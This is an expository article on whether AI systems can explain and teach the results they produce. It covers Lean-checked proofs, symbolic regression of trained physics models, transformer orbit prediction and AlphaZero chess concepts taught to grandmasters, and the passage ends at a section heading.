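# Using AI to explain and teach what AI has produced

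## From a checked result to an understood one

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now produce proofs, scientific models, programs and decisions that few people, and sometimes nobody, can follow. One proposed remedy is to have AI systems explain these results and teach them to people. The proposal draws on machine learning, mathematics, the philosophy of science and research on teaching. Its central question is whether such explanations help people understand more or only make them feel more confident.

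In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with the company's model Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of code for Lean, a proof assistant (software that checks every logical step of a proof written in a formal language). A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. The Hindustan Times reported that Alpöge could not yet fully explain it.

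For most of the history of mathematics, such a gap could hardly arise, because the only way to check a proof was to follow its reasoning. The number theorist Frank Calegari, writing as Persiflage (2026) in *Initial Thoughts on RH*, observed that a proof and its author's understanding of it are now "clearly two quite different things". A reader of his blog pointed to the classification of finite simple groups as a precedent. Mathematicians accept its proof, which fills thousands of journal pages, although nobody understands all of it. The precedent is only partial, because about a hundred mathematicians wrote that proof in pieces, and each piece had an author who understood it at the time. Alpöge conceded that he was not yet expert in the parts of the argument that Claude had worked out, so those parts had no such author.

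### Four states of a result

A machine-produced result is one that an AI system made and no person worked out first. It can be in any of four states, and mistaking one for another causes much confusion.

A result is "checked" when a reliable procedure has confirmed it. In Lean, a small program called the kernel does this. The Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that programmers have written the kernel in several languages as a safeguard, since a bug in one version is unlikely to recur in another. A result is "explained" when there is an account of how it works or why it is true, in terms its audience already knows. It is "understood" by a person who can use, check, adapt and explain it without the AI's help. It is "merely trusted" by a person who relies on it because of its source or track record, and who can use it but can't check, adapt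 or explain it without the AI's help.

A short program shows how someone can check a result without understanding it. The following function, known as Sakamoto's algorithm, takes a date in the everyday (Gregorian) calendar and returns the day of the week, from 0 for Sunday to 6 for Saturday.

```
def weekday(year, month, day):
    table = [0, 3, 2, 5, 0, 3, 5, 1, 4, 6, 2, 4]
    if month < 3:
        year = year - 1
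    return (year + year//4 - year//100 + year//400
            + table[month - 1] + day) % 7
```

The double slash divides and drops the remainder, while the percent sign keeps only the remainder. For 20 November 2026, the sum is 2,539, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 7, and 5 stands for Friday.

A computer can check this function completely. The Gregorian calendar repeats every 400 years, or 146,097 days, which is a whole number of weeks. Over the same span the sum inside the function grows by 497, a multiple of 7, so the function's answers repeat as well. If the function matches a reliable calendar on 146,097 consecutive dates, it is therefore correct for all later dates. Somebody who runs that comparison learns that the function is right, but not why the table begins 0, 3, 2.

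An ordinary year lasts 52 weeks and one day, so each year moves the weekday on by one. A leap year moves it on by one more, and the three divisions count the leap years. Starting from March, each month's entry in the table is the previous month's entry plus the number of days the previous month has beyond 28, with whole weeks dropped. For example, March has 31 days and its entry is 2, so April's entry is 2 + 3 = 5. The function treats January and February as the end of the previous year, so the leap day comes last and doesn't affect the other months.

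A reader who can repeat all this may still not understand the function. Suppose she needs weekdays in the Julian calendar, which Catholic Europe used until 1582 and which has a leap year every fourth year without exception. Based on the explanation, she might delete only the two terms that deal with centuries, but the function then gives Saturday for 4 October 1582, which was a Thursday. The table also contains a starting offset that suits only the Gregorian calendar, so every Julian answer has to move back two days. Someone who understands the function expects this kind of error, tests a date whose weekday she already knows, and can fix what she finds.

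The last person copies the function because it got his birthday right. He merely trusts it. The function happens to be correct, but it would still have got his birthday right if a typing error had changed the table's entry for another month.

A result need not pass through the four states in order. A false result can have a clear explanation, and the explanation of a correct one can have gaps, as was the case for the Riemann proof soon after its release. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), a 265-page working guide written with the help of three AI systems, rests the argument on one main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026), a later and much shorter account, also leaves one essential bound underived, although every step of the proof had by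 then been checked in Lean.

Outside mathematics, checks are usually weaker. The Hindustan Times noted that medicine and materials science have nothing comparable to Lean. Researchers in those fields can test a model on cases with known answers, but the test supports the model only as far as new cases resemble the old ones. They therefore have to take more on trust, and an error that nobody tested for will be found only if someone has a reason to expect a different answer.

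### What people need a result for

How much a person has to understand about a result depends on their purpose, which is usually to use it, catch its errors, extend it or teach it.

Using a result requires the least understanding of it. A forecaster who works with GraphCast, Google DeepMind's neural network for weather prediction, needs to know its inputs, its outputs and the conditions in which its forecasts have been accurate. She does not need to know the physics of the atmosphere, and GraphCast has no explicit equations for it either. *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) compares systems of this kind to Maya astronomy, which forecast eclipses with great precision without a concept of gravity.

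To catch errors, a person also needs some expectation of the answer that does not come from the system. The expectation can be modest, since anyone who knows that consecutive dates fall on consecutive weekdays can find a damaged entry in the calendar table without knowing how the table works. A user with no such expectation cannot tell a wrong answer from a right one. For this reason, Shalyt and colleagues argue that models which predict without explaining are harder to supervise, verify and trust. They draw on the philosopher Mario Bunge's point that a theory which only relates inputs to outputs lacks "conceptual handles", parts that a critic could question or prove wrong.

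To extend a result, a person needs the reason behind it. A piece of school algebra makes the difference plain. The product of two sums of two squares is always another sum of two squares: 5 is 2² + 1², 13 is 3² + 2², and their product, 65, is 7² + 4². The general rule is

(a² + b²)(c² + d²) = (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)²

Anyone can check the rule by multiplying out both sides, and then use it. But the multiplication doesn't show whether a similar rule exists for three squares, or four. Complex numbers offer a clue, because a² + b² is the squared length of a + bi, and when two complex numbers multiply, so do their lengths. A mathematician who sees this will ask which other kinds of number have lengths that multiply, and that question leads to rules for four squares and for eight. No such rule exists for three squares, since 3 and 21 are each a sum of three squares but their product, 63, is not.

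This is also why a checked proof of the Riemann Hypothesis left mathematicians wanting more. A large body of their work already assumed the hypothesis was true, so confirming it changed little about what they could do. They had hoped for ideas they could use elsewhere. "We really wanted to know why it was true," James Maynard of the University of Oxford told the New York Times, as quoted in the Hindustan Times. Maynard had said he was 98 or 99% confident in the proof.

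Teaching requires the most understanding. A teacher has to reach the result from whatever the pupil already knows, so they usually need more than one route to it, and they have to work out from a wrong answer what the pupil has misunderstood. A teacher who knows only the multiplication behind the rule for squares can show a pupil that the rule works but can't explain where "ac − bd" came from.

The history of physics offers a rough scale for these depths. Shalyt and colleagues divide it into pattern prediction, such as the Maya tables; laws that fit the data, such as Kepler's three laws of planetary motion; and theories built on principles, such as Newton's, from which Kepler's laws follow. In their reading, the best-known AI contributions have moved in the opposite direction. Early programs searched for explicit formulas, while recent successes such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes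 of proteins, give accurate answers but no law. They acknowledge that this account is approximate, and attribute the reversal to what researchers chose to pursue, since a model that predicts well is useful immediately.

They also raise the opposite view, that human understanding may be dispensable. Some discoveries might rest on mathematics that AI systems can pass among themselves but cannot explain to people, and trying to make people understand it would then only slow things down. This objection is strong for results that people only want to use. It is weaker where people still intend to catch errors or decide what to investigate next, though it becomes stronger if machines take over those jobs reliably. Another reason for people to understand the results does not depend on usefulness. Litt (2026), in *A beginning for mathematics*, assumes that AI systems will soon surpass people at most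 or all of mathematics but still sees more need for human mathematicians than before, provided that people value human understanding, because a machine's answers do not produce it by themselves. That condition is a value judgement, which measurements of AI ability cannot settle.

### Michie's three grades of machine learning

In 1988 Donald Michie, a British pioneer of AI, proposed three criteria for machine learning, the strictest of which requires that people learn from the system. A system meets the weak criterion if its predictions improve as it receives more data. It meets the strong criterion if it also states what it has learned in symbolic form, for instance as rules or formulas. The ultra-strong criterion adds that the system must teach people what it learned, so well that they perform better than they would have after studying the same data alone. In *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*,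 Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues contrast Michie's criteria with Tom Mitchell's 1997 definition, which became standard and is based only on predictive accuracy.

The grades correspond loosely to the states of a result. Measured accuracy is a kind of checking, a symbolic statement is material for an explanation, and better human performance is evidence of understanding. Lean code shows that the second match is weak, because all 17 million lines of the Riemann proof are in symbolic form, yet no person can read them through. Only the ultra-strong criterion tests what is in doubt, which is what a person can do afterwards.

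Teaching of this kind can also do harm, even when the theory being taught is accurate and written in readable symbols. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2020) compared people who were given machine-learned theories with people who studied a task unaided. The paper defined a "cognitive window" by two measurable bounds that a theory has to satisfy. People given a theory inside the window did significantly better than the unaided learners, and people given one outside it did significantly worse.

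Ted Chiang's very short story "Catching Crumbs from the Table", published in *Nature* in 2000 and written as an editorial in a scientific journal, imagines what happens if nobody meets the ultra-strong criterion. The superior researchers are "metahumans", people with enhanced minds, rather than machines. They share their findings in a form that ordinary people cannot understand. Human scientists have given up original research and instead study translations of metahuman work and take metahuman products apart to find out how they function. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) forecasts part of this scenario, saying that AI systems that form hypotheses and run experiments could investigate things too complicated for unaided human science.

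### The proposal and two doubts about it

In the simplest form of the proposal, the AI system that produced a result, or a different one, explains it to a person at that person's level. The system answers questions, in some versions through an extended dialogue, and sets exercises until the person can manage without help. This is attractive because an AI system can work through more material than any person could read, and can repeat an explanation to each learner as often as they like.

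An explanation may misdescribe the result it explains. Someone might say that the calendar function's table lists how many days each month has beyond four weeks. That sounds right, but such a table would begin 3, 0, 3, and the function's table does not. Researchers distinguish a faithful explanation, which describes how a result works or how the system actually reached it, from a plausible one, which people find convincing whether or not it is faithful. Using an explanation successfully does not show that it is faithful. As Shalyt and colleagues recall, Euclid and Ptolemy gave accurate accounts of how light travels and bends, based on mistaken premises about how vision works. A formal check of the result does not show faithfulness either, since Lean certifies the code, not an English summary of it. The certificate may even lead readers to trust a summary that nobody has checked.

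The other doubt is that people may learn to trust the explainer without ever understanding the result. A fluent explanation makes readers feel they have followed it, and if the explainer is always at hand, they never have to find out whether they did. This can happen even when the explanation is entirely true, as it was for the reader who could recite the account of the calendar function but then got the Julian date wrong. Comparing the explanation with the original provides evidence only on the first doubt, so the person must also be tested without the AI.

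These requirements determine the order of the work. First, somebody has to extract the part worth knowing from a trained model, a proof or a program, because nobody can simply read a network of a billion numbers. An AI system then explains that part, and a separate procedure checks the explanation against the original before anyone learns from it. Teaching comes next, and then the learner takes a test alone. Machines produce results faster than people can study them, so somebody must also choose which results are worth the effort. That choice depends on how many human hours the other steps take.

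## Extracting formulas from trained scientific models

The shortest useful account of a trained scientific model is a formula that gives nearly the same answers. Symbolic regression searches for such a formula by trying many short ones and keeping those that fit a set of data or reproduce a model's outputs. A physicist can read the formula, compare it with known laws and work out what it implies for unmeasured cases, none of which is practical with the millions of numbers inside a neural network. The review *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025) ranks such formulas as more informative than a list of the inputs that matter to a network, but harder to obtain.

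The idea is older than today's neural networks. King describes how BACON, a program that Patrick Langley, Herbert Simon and others began in the 1970s, looked for ratios, products and differences of measured quantities that stay constant. Such a search can find Kepler's third law from each planet's distance from the Sun and the length of its year. Jupiter is 5.20 times as far from the Sun as Earth is, and its year lasts 11.86 Earth years. The cube of 5.20 and the square of 11.86 are both about 140.6, and the two figures match for the other planets too. A more recent system, AI Feynman, recovered equations from the *Feynman Lectures on Physics*, a university textbook.

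### From a network to a formula

A program can search for formulas directly in the data, but the number of candidates soon becomes unmanageable, because M possible symbols can form M^L strings of length L. In *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (2020), Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues reduced the problem by training a neural network first and then looking for formulas that match small parts of it. Suppose a relation consists of two functions, and finding either one takes a billion trials. Searching for both at once means trying every pair, which takes a billion billion trials. If a network has already learned the two functions as separate parts, two searches of a billion trials each are enough.

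For this to work, the network's structure has to match the problem. Cranmer and colleagues studied bodies that attract or repel one another, so they used a graph network, which treats each body as a node and each pair of bodies as an edge. A small network within it, called the edge function, takes the properties of two bodies and outputs a list of numbers, called the message. The graph network adds up the messages that arrive at a body, and another small network turns the sum into the body's acceleration. This matches Newtonian mechanics, in which a force acts between each pair of bodies and a body's acceleration is the sum of the forces on it divided by its mass. The researchers trained the whole network on accelerations from simulations and never supplied the forces.

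After training, they isolated the edge function, fed it many pairs of bodies and recorded its messages as data for the symbolic regression. But a message of 100 numbers can encode the force in a form that no short formula matches. They therefore penalised the network during training for the total size of the numbers in its messages, which pushes most of them towards zero. In a two-dimensional simulation with an inverse-square force, the true forces accounted for 0.4% of the variation in the strongest message components without the penalty and 99% with it. The penalty did not always help. For electrically charged particles in two dimensions, it reduced the figure from 1.6% to 0.4%, while a network limited to two numbers per message reached 95%.

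Even a successful search may return something that needs decoding. For an inverse-square force in three dimensions, it gave

message ≈ (0.021 Δx m₂ − 0.077 Δy m₂) / r³

where Δx and Δy are differences in position, r is the distance and m₂ is the mass of the other body. Someone who knows Newton's law can recognise this as the pull per unit of the receiving body's mass, measured along a tilted axis. The power of r is three because each difference in position, divided by r, only gives a direction.

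After finding a formula, the researchers replaced the edge function in the model with it. They then refitted the formula's constants to the original data, because errors build up when one approximation is fitted to another. The remaining step is to test the formula on data that was not used in the training or the search.

### Searching and choosing

Cranmer and colleagues ran the search with a program called Eureqa. Later studies use PySR, an open-source program by Miles Cranmer that works on similar principles. PySR stores each formula as a tree. In the tree for m₂/(r × r), the division sign is at the top, with m₂ on one branch and r × r on the other.

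The program starts with a population of random trees and measures how far each tree's outputs are from the target. It then repeatedly draws a few trees, copies the fittest and alters the copy. A mutation changes one piece of a tree, such as by turning a plus sign into a times sign. A crossover swaps branches between two trees. For example, swapping the m₁ × m₂ in (m₁ × m₂) + r with the m₂ in m₂/(r × r) produces m₂ + r, which is useless, and (m₁ × m₂)/(r × r), which has the form of Newton's law of gravitation. Between these changes, a numerical optimiser adjusts the constants in a tree without altering its shape. Otherwise the program might discard a good shape only because its initial constants were wrong.

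PySR keeps the best formula it has found at each level of complexity, which in the simplest case is the number of operators, variables and constants in the tree. Because a longer formula can nearly always fit a little better, a choice based on accuracy alone would favour clutter. PySR therefore gives each formula a score:

score = −(ln L₂ − ln L₁) / (C₂ − C₁)

Here L₂ is the formula's loss, a measure of its average error, and C₂ is its complexity. L₁ and C₁ are the same quantities for the next simpler formula on the list. The score is the drop in the logarithm of the loss per added unit of complexity, so it is high when a few extra symbols cut the error by a large factor. The following numbers are invented.

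| Formula | Complexity | Loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| m₂/r | 3 | 0.90 | none |
| m₂/(r × r) | 5 | 0.12 | 1.01 |
| (m₁ × m₂)/(r × r) | 7 | 0.010 | 1.24 |
| (m₁ × m₂)/(r × r) + 0.002 | 9 | 0.0098 | 0.01 |

Going from complexity 5 to 7 divides the loss by 12. The natural logarithm of 12 is 2.48, and dividing that by the two added symbols gives a score of 1.24. Going from 7 to 9 reduces the loss by only 2%, so its score is close to zero. The rule picks the formula at complexity 7, although the one at complexity 9 is slightly more accurate.

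By default, PySR considers only formulas whose loss is at most 1.5 times the lowest, then picks the one with the highest score. In the example, this leaves the formulas at complexities 7 and 9, and the choice is the same. But if the loss at complexity 5 were 0.05, its score would be 1.45 and the score at complexity 7 would fall to 0.80. The score alone would then select a formula that omits one of the masses and has five times the loss of the formula at complexity 7. The second version of AI Feynman instead used minimum description length, which favours the formula that gives the shortest description of the data, counting both the formula and the corrections for its errors.

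### Dark matter and the solar system

Cranmer and colleagues also tried the method on a problem whose answer nobody knew. Dark matter gathers in clumps called halos, and cosmologists want to predict how dense the matter around a halo is, compared with the average, from the halos nearby. The data came from a simulation of the universe with 215,854 halos. The researchers linked every pair of halos less than about 150 million light years apart, which gave roughly 30 million links, and trained a graph network to predict the excess density δ. Its messages turned out to contain only one informative number. The search produced this formula:

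δ = C₁ + e / (C₂ + C₃M), where e = Σ (C₄ + Mⱼ) / (C₅ + (C₆dⱼ)^C₇)

M is the halo's own mass, Mⱼ and dⱼ are the mass and distance of each neighbour, and C₁ to C₇ are fitted constants. The new formula's average error was 0.0882, against 0.121 for a hand-designed formula based on the total mass within a fixed radius. Some of this improvement may come from the flexibility of having seven fitted constants instead of three.

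Better evidence comes from a harder test, in which the researchers removed the densest fifth of the halos, repeated the whole procedure on the rest, and obtained a formula of the same form. On the halos they had removed, the network's error rose from 0.0634 to 0.142, while the formula's rose only from 0.0811 to 0.0892. The formula therefore predicted the unfamiliar halos more accurately than the network did. It may be good science, but it could still fail a test of faithfulness, because its answers on those halos differed from the network's and so described the network poorly.

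*Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues, 2022) applied the approach to the solar system. It used the motions of 31 bodies (the Sun, the planets and the larger moons) from NASA's HORIZONS service, at half-hour steps from 1980 to 2013, and kept the last three years for testing. NASA computes these positions by fitting a model of gravitation to observations, so they are not raw telescope readings. The network also divided the total force on each body by an adjustable number, which therefore served as the body's mass.

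PySR tested more than a hundred million formulas against the trained edge function, and Newton's law of gravitation scored best. The formula also predicted the planets' paths more accurately than the network, whose predicted orbits began to drift after several months. The network's estimates of the masses were off by 9.1% on average. When Lemos and colleagues replaced the edge function with the formula and fitted the masses again, the error fell to 1.6%. The worst estimates were for bodies such as small outer moons, whose gravity barely affects the motion of anything else in the data.

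Lemos and colleagues built Newton's second and third laws of motion into the network and trained it on randomly rotated copies of the data so that it would treat all directions alike. They state that the rediscovery was only possible with such assumptions. The study therefore shows that the method can fill in a missing law within a framework that people supply, whereas Newton had to devise the framework too.

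Formulas that were new to scientists are harder to find. In their 2026 survey of AI in physics, Shalyt and colleagues list three AI contributions under new equations and laws. The first is the dark-matter formula of 2020. The second is a set of formulas for scattering amplitudes, the quantities physicists use to calculate the outcomes of particle collisions. Language models wrote these formulas directly, so nobody had to extract them from a network. The third is a computational method for working back from a simplified physical theory to a more detailed one. They put a question mark in the AI entry for new mathematical frameworks, a category whose human examples include calculus.

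### When several formulas fit

Several formulas can fit the same data equally well. In the solar-system study, a formula of complexity 17 predicted the orbits exactly as well as Newton's law, which had complexity 13, so the choice between them depended on simplicity. Lemos and colleagues therefore describe PySR's output as a narrower set of choices for further experiments, and do not claim that it finds the one right equation.

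A simple formula can also mislead. Einstein's theory of relativity gives a longer formula for the kinetic energy of a moving body than the ½mv² taught in school. At a tenth of the speed of light the two differ by less than 1%, so a search on slightly noisy data from slower bodies would return the school formula with an excellent score. At nine tenths of the speed of light, the true energy is more than three times what the school formula gives. No one could detect this error from the slow-body data alone, but a physicist who suspected that speed has an upper limit would know to look for it.

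A formula's simplicity depends on settings that people choose. If the program has an operator for squaring, r² takes two symbols instead of the three in r × r. Lemos and colleagues allowed only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, which excluded many strange formulas before the search began.

People also choose the variables. Cranmer and colleagues gave the search the distance r. With only coordinates, the search would have had to build r from three squared differences and a square root before it could try an inverse-square law. In the dark-matter problem, people had already grouped a grid of densities into halos, each with a mass, a position and a velocity. When the researchers withheld the masses, the search returned a formula of similar shape that used the relative speeds of neighbouring halos instead, with an error of 0.120. They suggest that speed stands in for mass, because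 heavier halos make nearby matter fall faster. A reader who saw only this second formula might conclude that speed, rather than mass, is the relevant variable.

King similarly observes that, for predictive models in general, people usually define the problem, fix the form of the inputs and outputs, select the data and decide what counts as success. He thinks no one has solved the problem of how a machine could invent concepts that its designers did not specify. Choosing the variables is a large part of that problem, since much of the work of finding a law may be deciding which quantities it should relate.

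### Predicting orbits without the law of gravitation

Extraction can also fail because the network hasn't learned anything like a law. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* using a transformer, the general-purpose type of network behind today's language models. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position in sequences of positions from ten million simulated solar systems. On solar systems outside the training data, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the true positions.

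Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the model had learned Newtonian mechanics. If it had, a little further training should have enabled it to predict gravitational forces, which depend only on masses and positions. They supplied the true forces at 1% of the points in our solar system, and the model's predictions for the remaining points were poor. Next they trained it to predict the strength of the force in about 10,000 simulated systems and ran PySR on its predictions for five different samples, which produced five different formulas. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not involve distance.

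They also ran a control to test whether the search was at fault. They gave a very simple method the true masses, velocities and positions, and it predicted each force from the two most similar cases on record. Using those predictions, PySR recovered Newton's law on all five samples.

The strange formulas are weak evidence by themselves, because symbolic regression always returns a formula. Vafa and colleagues had allowed sines, cosines and exponentials, so a double cosine may just be the best available fit to bad predictions. The disagreement between the samples is stronger evidence that the model didn't rely on a single law, because even a wrong law should have produced much the same formula each time. In a broader test, Vafa and colleagues trained copies of the model on 100 small sets of invented quantities that depended only on the masses, positions and velocities. The copies often gave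 similar answers for very different physical situations and different answers for similar ones. They conclude that the model had learned a collection of rules of thumb, each good for a particular task.

Vafa and colleagues found something similar in the board game Othello. They took a network that had learned to predict legal moves and trained it further to reconstruct the board. It often put pieces in the wrong places, but the wrong board frequently allowed the same legal moves as the right one. The original training had rewarded only predicting moves, and the network had kept about as much information about the board as that required. The researchers also gave the force problem to three language models from 2025, and the results were mostly poor. That trial covered only five solar systems, the prompt did not mention forces, and newer models have since replaced all three.

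*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the orbit model's failure to its design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate symbol, so the model began training with no information that neighbouring bins were close together. Liu and colleagues found that the trained model had recovered the layout of space only roughly. Without reliable distances, it could hardly represent a force that depends on distance. They replaced the bins with continuous coordinates and added noise to the training data, which made the model's errors less likely to accumulate as it extended an orbit. With these changes, the model learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had done.

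To get from Kepler to Newton, they shortened the stretch of past positions that the model could use. The reason is visible in the equation of motion. For a small time step Δt,

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t) Δt²

where r is now the planet's position and a its acceleration. A model that receives only the last two positions has everything it needs except the acceleration, so it has to compute that, and in an orbit the acceleration comes from gravity. A model that receives a long stretch of the orbit can fit an ellipse and continue along it without computing any force. Liu and colleagues report that long stretches did lead to the ellipse and short ones to an internal representation of Newtonian forces.

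Liu and colleagues' result weakens any claim that transformers cannot learn such laws, but supports the narrower point that accurate prediction does not show which law a model uses, or whether it uses one. They also studied an easier problem, with simplified orbits in which the central body always has the same mass, so a model trained on them cannot learn how force depends on that mass. Short memory is a very general assumption, but they knew that it suited Newton's equations. Researchers facing an unknown law would have to try several designs, and might find that more than one predicted well.

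### From a formula to an explanation

Even if a short formula holds up on new data and rival formulas have failed, it may only summarize what happens. Shalyt and colleagues give the example of Max Planck's early formula for the radiation of hot bodies, which fitted the data but had no principle behind it. Planck presented the formula in October 1900. In December he derived it from the assumption that energy comes in fixed portions, which became the starting point of quantum theory. The formula did not change, but the derivation gave physicists an idea they could apply to light, atoms and heat.

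A scientist who receives a formula from a machine similarly has to establish what each symbol stands for, derive the formula from something more general or show why it resists derivation, and find out where it stops being true. Cranmer and colleagues did part of this for a dark matter formula, explaining why it adds up the masses of a halo's neighbours and why distant neighbours count for less. Its other differences from the hand-designed formula were less clear to them, and they left these to a later study. Until somebody explains these differences, cosmologists can use the formula but have little basis for predicting when it will fail.

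The explanation that accompanies a formula can also be wrong. As Shalyt and colleagues recall, James Clerk Maxwell first reached his equations of electromagnetism using imaginary "molecular vortices". Physicists later discarded the vortices but kept the equations. An explanation therefore needs its own tests, preferably of predictions that the formula alone would not have suggested.

Some machine discoveries may have no short form that people can read, because there are far more possible rules than short formulas. Ten yes-or-no inputs allow 2¹⁰²⁴ different rules for a yes-or-no output, a number with 309 digits. Only about 10²⁶ strings of 20 symbols exist if each symbol can be any of 20, so almost none of those rules has a formula that short. Symbolic regression has worked well in physics because many physical systems obey compact equations. How a protein folds, or how a patient responds to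 a drug, may depend on thousands of details that a one-line formula cannot summarise.

However, the count does not show which rules occur in nature, and a failed search does not prove that no formula exists, since the search may not have included the right variables. Shalyt and colleagues add that if an AI system made a discovery in terms people could not follow, they might not recognise it as a discovery. They suggest measuring how far the system's model compresses what it predicts, which could at least show that it had found some regularity. A person who wants to learn from such a model could aim more modestly to extract individual ideas it uses, in the form of concept vectors, rather than everything it computes.

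## Extracting a model's concepts and teaching them to experts

A concept vector is a direction in a network's internal activations that corresponds to one idea the network uses. A teacher can use the vector to pick out examples that teach the idea without having to put it into words. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, extracting concepts from a chess program and teaching them to four grandmasters.

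Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. Even so, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* that many of the program's internal representations correspond to human chess concepts. Schut and colleagues looked for ideas that AlphaZero uses and people do not. Nobody could supply labelled examples of such ideas in advance, so the method had to work without labels.

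### From a rejected line to a concept vector

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. The network takes a position, suggests promising moves and estimates who is winning. The search follows these suggestions through a tree of possible continuations and selects the line of play with the best prospects. The tree also contains the lines the search rejected.

Schut and colleagues assume that a clear preference for one line has a reason behind it. The chosen line may increase something useful, such as piece activity, or avoid something harmful, such as losing a piece. When two lines have almost the same value, the choice may be arbitrary, so the researchers discard the pair.

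Each layer of the network represents a position as a list of numbers, its activations. The layer they concentrated on has 16,384 of them. A concept vector v is a list of weights, one per activation. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results gives the position's score for that concept. To find a vector, the researchers solve this problem:

minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ for every t ≤ T

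Here zₜ⁺ is the activations after t moves of the chosen line, zₜ⁻ is the activations after t moves of the rejected line, and T is the number of moves compared. The dot is the multiplying and adding just described, so the condition requires the chosen line to score at least as high as the rejected one at every step. For ideas that AlphaZero avoids, the researchers reverse the inequality. The quantity ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the weights with their minus signs dropped, and making it small pushes most weights to zero. The problem is convex, so any solution that can't be improved by a small change is the best one overall, and standard software can solve it reliably.

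As printed, the problem also has a useless solution, because a vector of zeros satisfies every inequality. A working program therefore has to require a minimum gap between the two scores. The invented example below has three activations and a minimum gap of 1.

| | Chosen line | Rejected line |
|---|---|---|
| After move 1 | 4, 3, 1 | 2, 3, 2 |
| After move 2 | 5, 2, 2 | 3, 3, 2 |

The weights (0.5, 0, 0) give the chosen line 2 against 1 after the first move and 2.5 against 1.5 after the second. The weights (0, −1, −1) also produce a gap of 1 both times, but their absolute values add up to 2 instead of 0.5. The method picks the first set, which explains the preference with a single activation.

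Schut and colleagues add inequalities by including rejected lines that branch off later from the chosen line. This makes a vector less likely to mix several ideas. But one search still supplies far fewer inequalities than there are weights, so some vector will nearly always fit, even if it represents nothing general.

The researchers therefore tested the method on concepts people had already labelled. According to the preprint, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), vectors for strategic themes from a standard set of puzzles satisfied 92% of the inequalities on positions held back for testing. When the researchers shifted the network's activations in the direction of a theme's vector, AlphaZero solved more puzzles on that theme. This is good evidence that the network uses such directions to choose moves, at least for concepts people already know.

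### Keeping what is teachable and new

The researchers looked for advanced ideas only in positions where AlphaZero and a slightly weaker version preferred different moves. They then put each vector through two filters.

The first filter tested whether another network could learn the concept. For each vector, the researchers collected "prototypes", positions in which the chosen line scores higher than a rejected one throughout. The student was a version of AlphaZero from earlier in its training, the latest one that agreed with the finished program on fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They trained it to imitate AlphaZero on some prototypes and tested it on the rest. As a control, they trained another copy of the student on random positions from AlphaZero's games, since any training from a stronger player might help. Students trained on the prototypes improved considerably more. This filter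 removed 97.6% of the vectors.

The second filter tested whether each concept was missing from human games. The researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from grandmasters' games through the network. In the main layer, AlphaZero's positions produced activations that varied in 8,269 independent directions, compared with 7,857 for the human positions. The researchers then tried to rebuild each concept vector from the main directions of each set, and kept it only if AlphaZero's set always gave the smaller error. This removed another 27.1%.

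The novelty filter detects what is rare in the moves people play, as AlphaZero's network represents them, so it may pass an idea that grandmasters know but seldom use. Schut and colleagues accept that a complex new concept will usually be related to familiar ones, such as sacrificing a piece for a long-term advantage. They say the novelty lies in how AlphaZero combines such ideas and where it applies them.

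### Four grandmasters

The four players, named in the preprint's acknowledgements, were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. All have won a world championship of some kind. Each player first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. In the teaching phase, they studied the same puzzles alongside the lines AlphaZero had calculated. Afterwards they tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

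Each player received different concepts, and nobody told them which concept a puzzle belonged to. Each saw 36 to 48 puzzles, counting those that appeared twice. The published scores are anonymous.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

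These changes follow from the counts, although the paper prints 16 and 6 for the last two players. Together, the four players solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the teaching and 24 of 51 after it.

In one of the puzzles, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first sent the bishop further up the board, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then withdrew it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The advanced pawn leaves Black's king exposed. In one continuation, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, normally a bad trade, and still stand better. Without the pawn's advance, White would be lost. After seeing the line, the grandmaster called the bishop move "clever". The grandmaster had solved none of the four puzzles on the concept before the teaching and two of four afterwards.

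The lesson did not always work. One concept was to value space on the board over material. Before the teaching, one player found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle on this concept. In a later puzzle, the player rejected AlphaZero's move because Black could reply with a rook move that kept an extra pawn. AlphaZero's calculations showed that the rook would be badly placed.

The players described some of the ideas as "something new" and "not natural". One player, who had preferred a sacrifice to AlphaZero's quiet pawn move, called that choice "too emotional". Another disputed AlphaZero's move in a drawn position because it forced an immediate draw, while other moves carried no risk and gave a human opponent chances to make mistakes. AlphaZero's training gave it no reason to prefer one drawing move to another. The study would still have marked this player's preference as an error, so its scores measure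 agreement with AlphaZero, which doesn't always match good play against people.

### What the scores can show

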